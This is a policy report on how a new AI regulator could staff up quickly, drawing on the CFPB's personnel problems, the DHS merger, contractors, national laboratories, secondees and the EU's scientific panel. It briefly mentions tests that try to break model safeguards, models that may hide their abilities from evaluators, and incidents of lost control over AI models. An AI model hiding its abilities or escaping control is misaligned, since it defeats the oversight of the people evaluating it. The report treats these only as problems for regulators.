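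At that point, 232 people, more than a third of the staff, had transferred from agencies that were handing over powers to the bureau. The bureau recruited widely for the rest. CFPB's *Growing our Human Capital* (2012) describes 40 college recruiting events, discussions that introduced risk and compliance specialists to examiners' work, and a network of more than 200 employees who had volunteered as recruiters and told their contacts about job openings. A Treasury unit screened most applicants. For some jobs, the bureau added structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions, or asked for work samples. After a year of operation, about 60% of employees had come from other federal agencies and 39% from outside government.

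The bureau supervised large banks from the day it opened, and it had issued or updated 23 rules by September 2013. To save time, it used payroll and personnel systems from other parts of government and paid the Treasury to process discrimination complaints. ASR Analytics judged that the bureau had started well. It rated 102 aspects of the bureau's performance and found none that fell short in every respect. But only five of the 13 ratings for personnel were in the top category, compared with 47 of 58 for communications.

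The table shows when the bureau put some of the missing personnel systems in place. The dates come from the audit, from GAO and from *The CFPB Can Enhance Its Diversity and Inclusion Efforts* (2015), a report by the Federal Reserve OIG, which oversees both the central bank and the bureau. Staff numbers are GAO's for the quarter-end nearest to each date.

| Date | Staff | Personnel system |
|---|---|---|
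| October 2011 | 646 | Feedback "conversations" in place of an appraisal system |
| September 2012 | 969 | First policy for workplace complaints other than discrimination |
| February 2013 | 1,175 | The bureau's own office for discrimination complaints |
| June 2013 | 1,233 | First grievance procedure agreed with the staff union |
| Late 2014 | 1,414 | Final process for qualifying as a full examiner |
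| February 2015 | 1,437 | Compulsory training in performance appraisal |

The bureau therefore had almost 1,000 employees before it had a written procedure for someone who wanted to complain about, say, an unfair manager.

### The ratings of 2012 and 2013

By fiscal 2012 the bureau had replaced the conversations with appraisals graded on a scale up to five. In autumn 2013 a consulting firm reported that black employees had been more likely than white employees to receive a three for fiscal 2012, and less likely to receive a four or five. In December the bureau finished its own analysis of the 2013 ratings, which found gaps by race, age and length of service, and between headquarters and field staff.

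A second firm, working for the inspector general, confirmed the main results. White employees received significantly higher ratings than black employees in both years and than Hispanic employees in 2013. Employees under 40 were rated higher than older colleagues in both years. The Federal Reserve OIG cautions that such gaps do not by themselves prove discrimination, because they could reflect real differences in performance. But the bureau's records and procedures gave it little basis for showing which explanation was right.

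The appraisal process had also become less careful as the bureau grew. In 2012 the bureau held 34 calibration sessions, in which managers compare their ratings to check that they apply the same standard. In 2013, after adding more than 300 people, it held nine. Over the same period, the share of employees with no record of a mid-year review rose from about 1% to almost 8%, and the share who had not signed theirs rose from about 2% to more than 16%. Managers did not have to attend training in how to rate people, and the personnel office had stopped keeping attendance records.

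Employees received their 2013 ratings that October. In the next three months they filed 80 informal grievances, up from 24 in the previous quarter, when the procedure was new. Most of the grievances between late 2013 and mid-2014 concerned ratings or written feedback. Formal discrimination complaints rose from nine in fiscal 2013 to 25 in fiscal 2014.

In March 2014 the newspaper *American Banker* published the rating gaps. A House subcommittee held the first of five hearings on 2 April, and five employees eventually testified about alleged discrimination and retaliation.

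### What employees told GAO

Members of Congress also asked GAO to investigate. Between April and June 2015 it surveyed all 1,389 bureau employees below executive level, and 62% replied. Half of the respondents agreed that success at the bureau depended more on merit than on personal connections or favouritism, and a third disagreed. Black respondents disagreed more often than white ones (41% against 26%), and women more often than men (37% against 25%).

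About 18% felt they had personally experienced discrimination at the bureau. About 27% disagreed that people in their office could challenge superiors without worrying about the consequences. Of the 77 respondents who had filed or helped with a grievance and answered the question, 55 disagreed that management had made a good-faith effort to settle it informally. By contrast, 32 of the 36 executives who replied to a separate survey thought that success depended on merit.

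Yet 84% of ordinary respondents said their colleagues were enthusiastic about the bureau's mission, and 85% said their immediate supervisor treated them fairly. The distrust was mostly of the organisation beyond their own team, roughly as Stinchcombe's account of strangers would predict.

The survey has serious limits. GAO found that employees' age and division affected whether they replied, and that answers also varied with age, so it did not generalize the results to the whole staff. The share who disagreed that merit mattered more could range from 21%, if every employee who did not reply had agreed, to 59%, if they had all disagreed. The survey also recorded perceptions, and GAO did not check individual claims.

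It is hard to say whether the bureau was worse than other agencies. In a government-wide survey in 2011, 28% of federal employees thought their own supervisor showed favouritism, and 53% thought other supervisors in their agency did. The questions differ too much for a direct comparison, but suspicion of favouritism was clearly common elsewhere. The bureau's own survey in summer 2015 had a better response rate, 79%. It found that 74% of staff believed they could report a suspected breach of the law without reprisal, compared with 61% across government. Both results could be right, because staff may feel safe reporting a breach of the law but not disagreeing with their boss.

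### Repairs

In January 2014, before the press reports, the bureau agreed with its union to design a new appraisal system, and it moved to a pass-fail rating in the meantime. It then paid employees who had averaged at least three in 2012 or 2013 as though they had received a five, which cost more than $4 million. Its diversity office held 48 listening sessions with over 300 employees, who complained of inexperienced managers and confusion about how the bureau hired people and set their pay. The bureau made training for managers compulsory, advertised temporary assignments to everyone and wrote clearer promotion rules.

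Formal grievances fell from 68 in fiscal 2014 to 31 in fiscal 2015, though some of the drop may be due to the pass-fail rating, which gives people less to complain about. By April 2016 the inspector general had closed ten of its 17 recommendations, but GAO thought it was too early to judge the overall effect.

The bureau's experience only partly supports imprinting. It abandoned its graded appraisals after two years, so a bad early choice did not have to be permanent. But replacing them took much longer. The bureau planned to introduce new performance standards for managers in fiscal 2017 and for everyone else in 2018, and to keep a temporary two-level rating until the end of fiscal 2019. The temporary rating would then have lasted six years, and some staff already complained that it did not hold poor performers accountable.

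The examiners' case fits Stinchcombe's argument better. To become fully qualified, examiners had to complete a final case-study exercise and meet other requirements that had not existed when many of them joined. In comments to GAO, 22 respondents objected to this. They had accepted the job on the earlier terms and had a reason to defend those terms.

### Speed, newness or politics?

The bureau blamed missing policies and an appraisal system that was too sophisticated for a new agency. Both problems came from being new, and they could have arisen even if the bureau had hired half as many people. Managers who had often never rated anyone before were using an untested system to rate people from many backgrounds.

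Rapid growth probably made this worse. Even if nobody had left, at least a quarter of the people employed in September 2013 had been there for less than a year. The drop in calibration sessions and the missing reviews are what one would expect if managers and personnel staff had too much to do. Staff in the personnel office, who had to recruit people and write the rules at the same time, were among the unhappiest in GAO's survey. Almost half of the office's 35 respondents disagreed that managers were held accountable for how they treated staff.

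The timing of the complaints does not show whether rapid growth caused them. Grievances peaked when the workforce was growing by only 4% a quarter, long after the hiring rush of 2011, but employees could not use the union procedure until June 2013. Older agencies can have such problems too. In 2013, GAO urged the SEC, then 79 years old, to improve its personnel management.

The rating gaps and the peak in grievances both came before the first hearing, so politics cannot have caused them, but it did make them far more damaging. Republicans, who controlled the House committee and had opposed the bureau's design from the start, now had documents and witnesses to use against it. The inspector general received the same request to review diversity at the Federal Reserve Board, and the inspectors general of five other financial regulators received similar requests, but the hearings on alleged retaliation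 concerned the bureau. A year of these hearings may also have influenced employees' answers to GAO.

Political opposition had also done some harm earlier. Senate Republicans refused to confirm any director unless Congress changed the bureau's structure, so it opened without one and could not use its full powers until January 2012. The Senate did not confirm a director until July 2013, and the bureau made many of its founding personnel decisions in the two years before that.

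Most likely, newness created the weaknesses, rapid hiring spread them to more people, and political opponents made the consequences worse. The evidence doesn't show exactly how much each contributed. An AI regulator could expect all three, particularly if the companies it regulates have allies in Congress.

### What to set up before mass hiring

An agency can start recruiting before its personnel system is complete. Had the CFPB waited, its legal duties would have gone undone, and waiting could use up most of a one-year slowdown. A few simple arrangements would have prevented much of the trouble.

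Staff appraisal should start with a pass-fail rating and regular written feedback. The bureau ended up with that system after spending $4 million to undo its first attempt. A regulator can add finer grades, and link them to pay, once its managers have rated the same kind of work for a year or two and compared their standards. It should also publish the requirements for becoming a qualified evaluator or inspector before it hires the first large group, even if some of them are provisional.

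From the first day, employees need a way to complain to someone outside their chain of command. The regulator could use another department's procedure, as the bureau did for discrimination cases, but that procedure has to cover ordinary disputes too. In fiscal 2014 the bureau received about nine informal grievances for every 100 employees. At that rate, a regulator with 500 employees would receive about 45 a year, perhaps 30 of them in the three months after a disputed round of ratings. A couple of trained people could handle that number if they were in place beforehand.

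Delegation is easier to overlook. The bureau was missing 16 assistant directors, so many of its early recruits had no permanent head of office to settle a dispute. A third of GAO's respondents thought their starting salary was unfair, and of the 239 who had raised the matter, 176 were dissatisfied with the response. A short written list of who may set a salary, assign work, approve a promotion or sign off a report would take almost no effort. An AI regulator would also need to name who can order a company to stop using a model, and who takes over if that person is away.

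Good records help an agency find out whether a complaint is justified. The bureau tracked grievances in a spreadsheet that its officials considered unreliable, and 10 of the first 24 entries lacked a date for the informal response or outcome. A regulator should record the reasons for hiring, pay and promotion decisions when it makes them, because the managers involved may have left by the time anyone asks. It can then compare outcomes across groups every few months and correct a problem while it affects dozens of people rather than hundreds.

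Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months, which would be long enough to set up all of this, provided the regulator had a director and a few senior managers early in that period. The CFPB made good use of the year before it opened to recruit people, but it put off writing too many of the rules they would work under.

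## Building an agency from transferred units

A government can skip most recruitment by moving existing units, with their staff, into a new agency. The CFPB got more than a third of its early staff from the agencies whose powers it took over. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) got nearly all of its staff this way. Congress created it in November 2002, and most of its 22 agencies and offices joined on 1 March 2003. They brought an estimated 170,000 employees, according to GAO. Hiring that many people would have taken almost 18 months even at the TSA's pace in late 2002, which was about 9,600 a month.

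The agencies brought their old duties too. The Coast Guard, from the Transportation Department, still had to rescue people at sea, and the Secret Service, from the Treasury, still had to investigate counterfeiting. Most of the 170,000 people were therefore already busy, and the merger added little capacity for the better coordination Congress wanted between the agencies.

### A small headquarters

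The headquarters was the only entirely new part of the department, and it was tiny compared with the agencies it had to run. The large agencies had their own budgets, lawyers, personnel offices and allies in Congress, so they could often operate without it.

In January 2003 GAO put the merger on its High-Risk List of federal programmes that are vulnerable to waste or mismanagement, or need major change. It cited the size of the job, the management problems some of the agencies already had, and the harm failure could do. By 2007 GAO was warning that even less demanding transformations of large organisations can take at least five to seven years (*GAO Report Finds DHS Performance Lacking*, American City & County).

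Headquarters was slow to gain control of what the agencies bought. In 2006 it dissolved the council meant to check whether their major purchases were necessary, and it did not bring the council back until 2014, according to *Progress Made Strengthening Management Functions, but Work Remains* (Currie, 2021).

Changes of leadership cannot have helped. The Senate confirmed four secretaries in the department's first 14 years, but six people ran it between January 2017 and January 2021, four of them as acting secretary. Each of the department's two attempts at a single finance system began under one secretary and ended under the next, though the change of secretary may not be why they failed.

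### Finance and personnel systems

The first of those attempts ran from fiscal 2004 to 2006 and the second from 2007 to 2011. GAO's *Actions Needed to Improve Systems Modernization and Address Coast Guard Audit Issues* (2023) describes what came next. In 2014 the department gave up on a single system and began replacing finance systems a few agencies at a time. It first relied on the Interior Department to run the new system, then decided that Interior could not deliver what it needed. The Coast Guard switched to the new system in December 2021, as part of a $510 million programme that also covered two other agencies. Nine months later, DHS reported that it was not effective, suitable or reliable.

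In March 2025 the disaster agency, FEMA, was still using six separate systems for finance and purchasing, according to *Key Areas for DHS Action and Congressional Oversight* (Currie, 2025). According to GAO, it planned to switch to a new system in December 2026, more than 23 years after it joined DHS.

Merging the personnel systems went no better. DHS started the project in 2003 but had made little progress by 2010, partly because the agencies were not committed to it. That year the deputy secretary barred them from spending money on their own personnel systems without approval from headquarters. The department then set 15 goals for the project. GAO's *Actions Needed to Address Longstanding Gaps in Human Resources IT* (2025) reports that the department had missed 12 of them by 2020 and spent at least $262 million on the project between 2005 and 2023.

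In 2011 DHS had seven separate systems for handling appointments, departures and other personnel changes, which made everyday management harder. Some took time to register that an employee had left, creating a security risk. DHS also told GAO that its disjointed hiring process limited the number of trained people it could send to emergencies.

### The personnel rules that a court blocked

Congress had allowed the department to write its own personnel rules. Those rules, called MaxHR, would have replaced General Schedule grades with broad pay bands and linked raises to performance. They would also have limited what unions could negotiate and created an internal board to settle labour disputes.

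The department published the final rules on 1 February 2005. Unions sued, and on 12 August a federal judge blocked parts of the system, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security and Labor-Management Relations*. The judge objected that the independent authority for federal labour disputes would become a "rubber-stamp reviewer" of the department's board, according to Nextgov's *Judge blocks DHS' move to new personnel system* (2005). An appeals court upheld the injunction. The entire system was later repealed, and AFGE, the largest federal employees' union, credits its own lobbying for the repeal.

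An agency that hires from scratch can set its terms before anyone accepts a job, but DHS was changing the terms of existing employees, who had unions and could lose out from the change. Its later cybersecurity pay system avoided most of that conflict by covering only a small group of specialists, though it took almost seven years to launch.

### More than 100 committees

Both chambers of Congress created homeland security committees after the 2001 attacks but left much of the older committees' authority in place, as the House Rules Committee Democrats (2014) noted. The number of committees and subcommittees overseeing the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) then grew from 86 to 108, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Stopping the Chaos*. The Defense Department, with ten times the budget, had 36. The Atlantic Council (2020) still counted more than 90 for DHS.

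The Annenberg Foundation Trust at Sunnylands and Aspen Institute's *Task Force Report on Streamlining and Consolidating Congressional Oversight* (2013) gives the most detailed account of the burden of answering Congress. In the Congress of 2011 to 2013, the department's staff took part in 289 hearings and more than 4,300 briefings and other meetings, or more than eight every working day. In 2009, answering Congress took 66 work-years, equivalent to less than one employee in 2,500. The total burden was therefore small, but much of it fell on the senior people who were supposed to be integrating the department.

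Conflicting instructions may have done more harm than the paperwork. By 2013 Congress had never passed a general law setting the department's priorities, although it passes one for the Defense Department almost every year. Some members of the task force had run or served in the department, so they had an interest in blaming Congress, but the 9/11 Commission had called for the same reform in 2004.

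### How long each function took

In 2010 GAO and the department agreed on 30 results that would show its management was in order. The table shows how many it had fully achieved. The counts for 2021 come from Currie, and those for 2023 follow from GAO's High-Risk List update that year and its review of the finance systems.

| Management function | Results required | Achieved by September 2021 | Achieved by February 2023 |
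|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Major purchases | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Information technology | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Finance | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Integration of these functions | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 30 | 18 | 22 |

In 2013, GAO narrowed its high-risk listing from the whole merger to the department's management. It narrowed the listing again in 2023, to information technology and finance, so personnel and major purchases took about 20 years to meet GAO's standard. Auditors first approved the department's financial statements for fiscal 2013, after ten years. As of fiscal 2024, they had still not approved the internal controls behind the statements, and the department hopes to fix the remaining weaknesses by November 2029.

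These dates exaggerate how long the department was badly run. It could pay its staff and buy equipment from the start, and GAO's standard requires sustained good practice, not just a working office. But GAO considered personnel management complete in 2023 even though the department had failed to merge its personnel systems, so an area listed as complete in the table may still have had unsolved problems.

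Progress can also be lost. In October 2025 the department dissolved a key office that oversaw major purchases, and some purchasing programmes have lost up to 20% of their staff, according to HSToday's *DHS Acquisition Costs Rise by $11.4B as Programs Adapt to Changing Conditions*.

### Staff morale

In 2018, DHS had the lowest staff engagement of 20 large and very large federal agencies, according to GAO's *DHS Management*. Its scores had fallen for five years before recovering slightly. FEDagent's *How Federal Law Enforcement Agencies Ranked in the Best Places to Work* reports that by 2023 DHS had risen to 14th of 17 large agencies in a ranking based on similar survey data, and was the most improved of them.

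The merger was probably not the only cause. Many of the department's employees search passengers or patrol the border, which can be tedious or dangerous work. The Justice Department, which also employs many law enforcement officers but was not formed by a recent merger, ranked 16th in 2023. Still, morale stayed poor for too long to be explained by staff needing a year or two to settle in.

### The case for the merger

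Airport screeners, border agents and the Coast Guard kept doing their jobs while the department's headquarters struggled with its finance software. GAO judged that by 2011 the department had put key homeland security operations in place and achieved important goals in many areas. It also considered the early focus on operations understandable, given the threat. DHS (2021) called the integration work "herculean", and the record supports that description.

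The department has been fairly good at correcting faults that others find. It had carried out 84% of the recommendations GAO made four years earlier, compared with 70% across government, according to Currie's 2025 testimony. Several of the agencies already had serious management problems when they joined, so some of the weaknesses GAO found would have existed without a merger. The Defense Department, which dates from 1947, was also on the High-Risk List for its financial management in 2023.

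Nobody can observe how the 22 agencies would have performed separately, but the evidence suggests that a merger can preserve existing work while taking a decade or more to produce a well-integrated organisation. A new agency that hires its own staff can build a single organisation from the start, but it does very little work at first.

### Assembling an AI regulator

An AI regulator could start with CAISI, a security unit from DHS or an intelligence agency, and part of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, which restricts sales of advanced chips. These three units would be far easier to combine than the 22 that formed DHS, because only three pairs of units would have to learn to work together, compared with 231 at DHS, and a few hundred people could share one building. But the study of Dutch firms described earlier found that acquisitions began to help a firm's own hiring only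 two to four years later, so the benefit to a regulator might come after a slowdown had ended.

Security clearances would transfer almost at once, because US agencies generally have to accept one another's. A cleared specialist could start within weeks instead of waiting for a new clearance, which can take a year or more. Transferred staff would also keep their grade, pay and pension, at least at first. The Homeland Security Act, for instance, protected most transferred employees for one year from cuts in grade or pay caused by the move. This keeps people from leaving, but it can put two pay systems in one office. For example, CAISI began inside NIST, which uses pay bands instead of General Schedule grades.

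A law can transfer legal authority on the new agency's first day and keep existing rules and licences in force. But the power to license chip exports does not include the power to enter an AI company and test its models. Export law also restricts who may see the information that companies submit with licence applications. A bill would have to grant the new powers and allow the transferred units to share their information.

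Shared working methods would take longer. Standards staff usually write voluntary guidance with companies' help, export-control staff investigate companies and penalise them, and security staff keep most of what they learn secret. If an evaluation revealed a dangerous capability, standards staff might want to publish the finding, export-control staff to save it as evidence, and security staff to classify it. The head of the regulator would need to settle such questions before the first case. Staff would also take time to become loyal to the regulator, particularly if they expected to return to their old departments or still depended on them for promotion.

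Technical depth in AI would be the largest gap. Suppose the regulator takes over 300 people, of whom 40 are experienced model evaluators. An agency that started with 40 people and grew by 42% a year, as in the earlier example, would need almost six years to reach 300. But a regulator of 500 would need about 180 technical staff, and transferred export-control officers would not already know how to evaluate models. If the evaluation team hired 20 newcomers at the start, bringing it to 60, and then grew by 42% a year, it would take a little over three years to reach 180. Security specialists might learn faster than other recruits, which would shorten that somewhat.

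The transfer would still help, because the other 260 people could handle inspections, investigations and security while the regulator used its limited hiring and training capacity for evaluators. The regulator should take only units whose current work it needs, since every unit brings duties that someone must continue. It should use the Commerce Department's payroll and finance systems throughout the slowdown rather than build its own. Its head should control all the units' budgets from the first day. DHS headquarters lacked similar control over personnel systems for seven years.

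Congress would have to simplify its oversight of the new regulator. Standards, export controls and homeland security each fall under a different committee in each chamber, so a regulator built from these three units would start with at least six committees overseeing it. The bill that creates the regulator could name one lead committee in the House and one in the Senate. That would be easier to do at the start than after the other committees had grown used to overseeing it.

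## Contractors, laboratories and seconded staff

An agency with no suitable unit to take over can still pay outsiders for technical work or borrow their employees. The UK's Frontier AI Taskforce, which later became AISI, soon did both. Its department employed one frontier AI researcher when the taskforce started in June 2023. Eleven weeks later, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced its first partners, including Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm, and ARC Evals (now METR), a non-profit that had already tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release.

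The Frontier AI Taskforce had 11 partner organisations after 18 weeks, according to its second report. Together they prepared demonstrations of AI risks for an international summit on 1 November, about four months after the taskforce began. If the taskforce had taken the US federal average of 101 days to hire each person, its first recruits would have started work less than a month before the summit.

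### Decisions an agency has to keep

US law reserves some tasks, called inherently governmental functions, for government officials. These tasks include setting policy, awarding contracts, directing federal employees and approving licences. A contractor may test a model and recommend that the regulator block it, but an official has to make the decision. In 2011 guidance, the White House budget office also told agencies to keep enough of their own staff in critical work to stay in control of it, but did not specify how many that would take.

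The EU has a similar rule. The European Commission may appoint outside experts to evaluate a model, but only the Commission can order a company to restrict it. Either rule is easy to satisfy on paper, but if nobody inside the agency can tell whether a test was sound, the official who signs the decision is just passing on the contractor's opinion.

### Service contracts

Under a service contract, the agency specifies what it wants and the contractor directs the people who produce it. US agencies generally may not supervise a contractor's employees as they would their own.

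How long a contract takes to set up depends heavily on whether suppliers have to compete. In 2025 AISI wanted an organisation to find, employ and pay the experts behind the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review chaired by Yoshua Bengio. Its parent department, DSIT, gave notice of the plan on 23 April in *International Resource* (2025) and published the £720,000 award 26 days later. A competition for £545,000 of cyberattack tests took longer, even though only suppliers on an existing list could take part. Bids closed on 22 August 2024 and work began 103 days later, according to Contracts Finder (2025).

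The EU AI Office took about nine months to go from opening a tender for technical help to having a first contract announced. The tender opened at the start of May 2025, as MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) reported. Bids were due in late August, after the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models had begun to apply. The first winner announced its contract on 2 February 2026, in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI Staff, 2026).

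Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reports that the tender is worth €9.08 million and has six lots. Five cover particular risks, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and the sixth covers software for testing AI agents. FAR.AI, a non-profit, leads two other organisations and three subcontractors in work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Over three years they will model how such attacks might happen, build tests and try to break models' safeguards. If all six lots last three years, the tender costs about €3 million a year, roughly what ten technical employees would cost at IFP's estimate for the United States.

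Contracts can also grow. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) records an award of £5 million, twice the initial estimate. The contract attracted 18 bids, so there was competition, but a bidder still has to find evaluators. One of FAR.AI's partners, SecureBio (2026), reports that it had already won similar work from CAISI. Two governments that rely on the same small organisation have less combined capacity than their contracts suggest.

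### Research centres and national laboratories

A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a body run by a non-profit, university or company that works for government under a long-term contract. The sponsoring agency sets the programme, and the centre manages its own staff. The centre can see sensitive government information and, in return, accepts limits on competing with ordinary companies. The 41 centres spent $31.8 billion on research and development in fiscal 2025, according to NCSES's *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*. Some are small, such as a healthcare centre that NCSES's *Federal obligations for research and experimental development* lists as receiving $16 million for research in fiscal 2024.

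Setting up a new centre takes too long to help during a short slowdown. Before the centre starts, its sponsor must show that existing organisations cannot do the work, and must publish notices over at least 90 days. NIST first announced plans for a cybersecurity centre in April 2013, and in September 2014 it chose MITRE, a non-profit, to run it. An AI regulator in the Commerce Department might get help sooner by giving work to that centre, if the centre's contract covers the subject.

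Most of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories are also FFRDCs, and other agencies can pay for their work. The contracts to run them often last decades, so their specialists can build up experience that would be lost when a short project ended. The same group has run Idaho National Laboratory since 2005, under a contract that lasts until 2029, according to the Department of Energy (2026).

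The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has relied on Department of Energy laboratories since the 1970s. In July 2009 it had 186 active agreements with them, worth $365 million, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Management of Agreements with Department of Energy Laboratories* (2010). Most lasted one to five years. Under the longest, which began in 1997, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory reviewed the environmental effects of renewing reactor licences, while the NRC decided whether to renew them.

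The NRC's new-reactor office had only 11 of the agreements, but they made up 40% of the total value. The office had recently expanded, and work by the laboratories probably allowed it to review applications that its own staff could not yet handle.

US laboratories have begun to do similar work on AI. In 2024 the Energy Department's nuclear security agency started testing whether Anthropic's models would reveal dangerous nuclear information, in a classified setting that few private evaluators could enter. In August 2025 Anthropic described a filter it had built from the agency's list of warning signs, which let the company use the government's knowledge without seeing the secrets behind it. In November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, set up a testing taskforce that included ten national laboratories. Laboratories help most where they already have the expertise, as in nuclear weapons,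 and much less when an evaluator is trying to find out whether a model is hiding its abilities.

### People on loan

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets a US federal agency borrow someone from a university, state government, federally funded research and development center or qualifying non-profit for up to two years, and extend the loan by up to two more. Companies cannot take part. The home employer usually keeps paying the person and the agency reimburses some or all of the cost, so the salary can exceed the federal ceiling. The agency doesn't have to advertise the position, so the loan can begin as soon as the two employers agree and any security checks are finished. A secondee works under the agency's direction and can do some work that contractors may not, but must follow federal conflict-of-interest law.

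The National Science Foundation, which funds university research, has long used such loans to bring in academics who know the latest work in their fields. It had 184 of them full-time in 2012. Its inspector general calculated that each cost about $36,000 a year more than a permanent employee would have, or $6.7 million altogether. The foundation also has to keep these academics away from grant applications by their own universities.

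The UK taskforce borrowed the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to design tests of AI's social effects. Yarin Gal became the taskforce's research director while remaining an associate professor at Oxford. He might not have accepted a job that meant giving up his research group.

Fellowships are another way to bring in specialists for a year or two. The best-known US scheme, run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, has traditionally taken applications each autumn for places that start the following September. A regulator that missed the deadline could wait almost two years for its first fellows. If a charity pays the fellows, they cost the agency less, but the agency then has to ask who funds the charity.

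### The EU's panel of 60 experts

The AI Act's Scientific Panel advises the AI Office on dangerous models and how to test them. Applications opened on 16 June 2025, and the Commission appointed the members on 1 June 2026, according to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026). Recruiting these part-time advisers therefore took almost a year, including more than eight months after applications closed.

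The selection rules may have slowed the panel's formation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) caps the panel at 60 people. Each member state must have at least one member, if a suitable candidate applies, and can have no more than three. But up to a fifth of the panel can come from outside the EU and its closest partners, whereas the AI Office can employ only EU citizens. Eleven members on the European Commission's list come from outside those countries, including Bengio, from Canada, and Miles Brundage, an American who used to work at OpenAI.

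Panel members serve for two years and mostly keep their university jobs. The Commission assigns each task to a lead expert and two contributors, and pays them only for tasks the AI Office requests. If a majority agrees, the panel can also warn the AI Office about a dangerous model on its own initiative, but that work is unpaid. To obtain a company's documents, the lead expert needs support from a third of the panel, and the AI Office can still refuse the request.

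In October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which people had lost control of AI models. A panel of sixty experts can give an agency good advice at short notice, but it can't replace staff who test models every day.

### Accredited private evaluators

A government can also approve private laboratories and make companies pay them for tests. This costs taxpayers little, but the regulator first has to write a standard that different laboratories can apply in the same way. NIST has used private laboratories for encryption products since 1995. They test each product, and government staff check the results before issuing a certificate. By 2023 companies were waiting more than a year for that check. More laboratories would only have lengthened the queue, because there were too few officials to review their reports.

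Delegating work to a company's own employees is riskier. The US aviation regulator lets aircraft manufacturers' staff carry out much of its certification work. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, a House committee concluded in 2020 that the arrangement had created conflicts of interest and weakened oversight.

The times in the table for laboratories, loans and accreditation are rough estimates. The other times come from the cases above.

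| Route | Time to set up | Independence from AI companies | Knowledge the agency keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service contract | One to nine months | Varies by supplier | Reports and tests, but little practical skill |
| New FFRDC | Over a year | High | Stays at the centre |
| National laboratory | Weeks or months under an existing agreement | High, unless it also works for the companies | Stays at the laboratory |
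| Staff loan | Weeks or months, plus any clearance | Usually high | Leaves with the person |
| Fellowship | Up to two years | Depends on the funder | Some, if fellows stay |
| Expert panel | About a year | High, with strict rules | Written advice |
| Accredited evaluators | Probably years | Low if companies choose and pay them | Little, unless it sees the raw results |

### How many experts an agency needs to check the work

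Experienced in-house staff have to decide what to test, judge whether a contractor's method would work and repeat part of the test themselves. Suppose this oversight takes 0.15 years of their time for each year of outside work. A regulator that outsourced the work of all 180 technical staff would then need 27 in-house experts overseeing contractors full-time, almost as many people as METR employs. If oversight took twice as long, it would need 54. It would also need people to explain the results in court.

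Overseeing contractors takes time from the same people who train recruits. Suppose ten experienced evaluators can each spare 30% of their time, for a total of three person-years a year. They could oversee 20 contractors or train ten newcomers, at the earlier rate of 0.3 person-years each. Those newcomers could then help train the next group. The table shows how much each choice adds to the agency's output, after subtracting the time spent on oversight or training.

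| | 20 contractors | Training recruits |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 17 years of work | 2 |
| Year 2 | 17 | 14 |
| Year 3 | 17 | 38 |
| Total | 51 | 54 |
| Experienced staff at the end | 10 | 80 |

In a one-year slowdown, contractors are clearly better. Over three years the totals are almost equal, but the agency that trained recruits ends up with eight times as many experienced staff. The example favours training by assuming that the agency can find 70 suitable recruits and that none of them leave. It also assumes that contractors are available on the first day. A regulator facing a slowdown of uncertain length could use contractors early on, then shift its experts' time towards training as recruits arrive.

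### Signs that an agency has too few experts

One warning sign is that staff cannot explain why they chose a supplier. The NRC's auditors examined 38 justifications for using a national laboratory. They found that 20 were weak and that 32 contained no evidence that staff had considered a private company. The auditors then described 18 types of work to executives at a private research organisation, who were confident that they could do 12. The auditors acknowledged that this didn't prove the organisation could do the work. Contracts awarded without competition also attract political attention. In March 2026 the NRC's chairman answered questions from Congress about two of them (Nieh, 2026).

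Another sign is that nobody outside the team buying the work has reviewed the decision to buy it. At the NRC, 146 of the 186 agreements had no independent review, mainly because the rules required one only above $1 million. The commission also received no audits of the laboratories' spending, even though Energy Department auditors had questioned $11 million of costs in eight reports, and some of that money could have been the NRC's. GAO found a similar gap at the Defense Department, where the office overseeing its ten FFRDCs had no guaranteed access to yearly performance data.

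These audits looked at paperwork, and they do not show that the laboratories' technical work was poor. The NRC's auditors blamed unclear guidance and missing reviews, not a shortage of experts. An AI regulator should therefore watch for more direct signs too:

- contractors write the specifications for their own work
- no in-house evaluator can rerun a contractor's test
- the regulator accepts every report without asking for changes
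- one person supervises several large contracts, as at the TSA in 2002

If two or three of these are true, the regulator should stop signing new contracts until it has more people to oversee them.

### When evaluators depend on AI companies

Outside evaluators often depend on AI companies for access to unreleased models, and some also depend on them for income. An evaluator that writes a critical report could lose both. A regulator can reduce this pressure by choosing and paying the evaluators itself and using its legal powers to get them access.

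The EU bars members of its Scientific Panel from working for an AI provider or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. In its *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025), the European Commission also asks applicants about jobs, advisory roles and research funding over the previous five years, and publishes the answers. These rules may not cover an expert who has no personal contract with AI companies but whose employer sells evaluations to them, so the regulator would have to judge that case from the expert's answers.

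Conflicts can also involve the regulator's own contracts. Adam Gleave, a co-founder of FAR.AI, sits on the panel that advises the AI Office on evaluation methods, while the office pays FAR.AI to develop some of those methods. The Commission has to consider such conflicts when it assigns each task, so it can give that advisory work to someone else. Panel members have to update their declarations of interests only when their circumstances change, but the EU's food safety agency asks its experts for a new declaration every year (EFSA, 2025).

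Strict conflict-of-interest rules can leave an agency with nobody to do the work. The NRC's auditors found potential conflicts in six of 37 laboratory agreements, and the commission had waived its rules for three of them. It allows a waiver when it cannot remove the conflict and nobody else is available to do the work. An AI regulator would probably need waivers more often, because it would have fewer evaluators to choose from. It should publish each waiver with the reason for it, and have its own staff repeat the most important tests.

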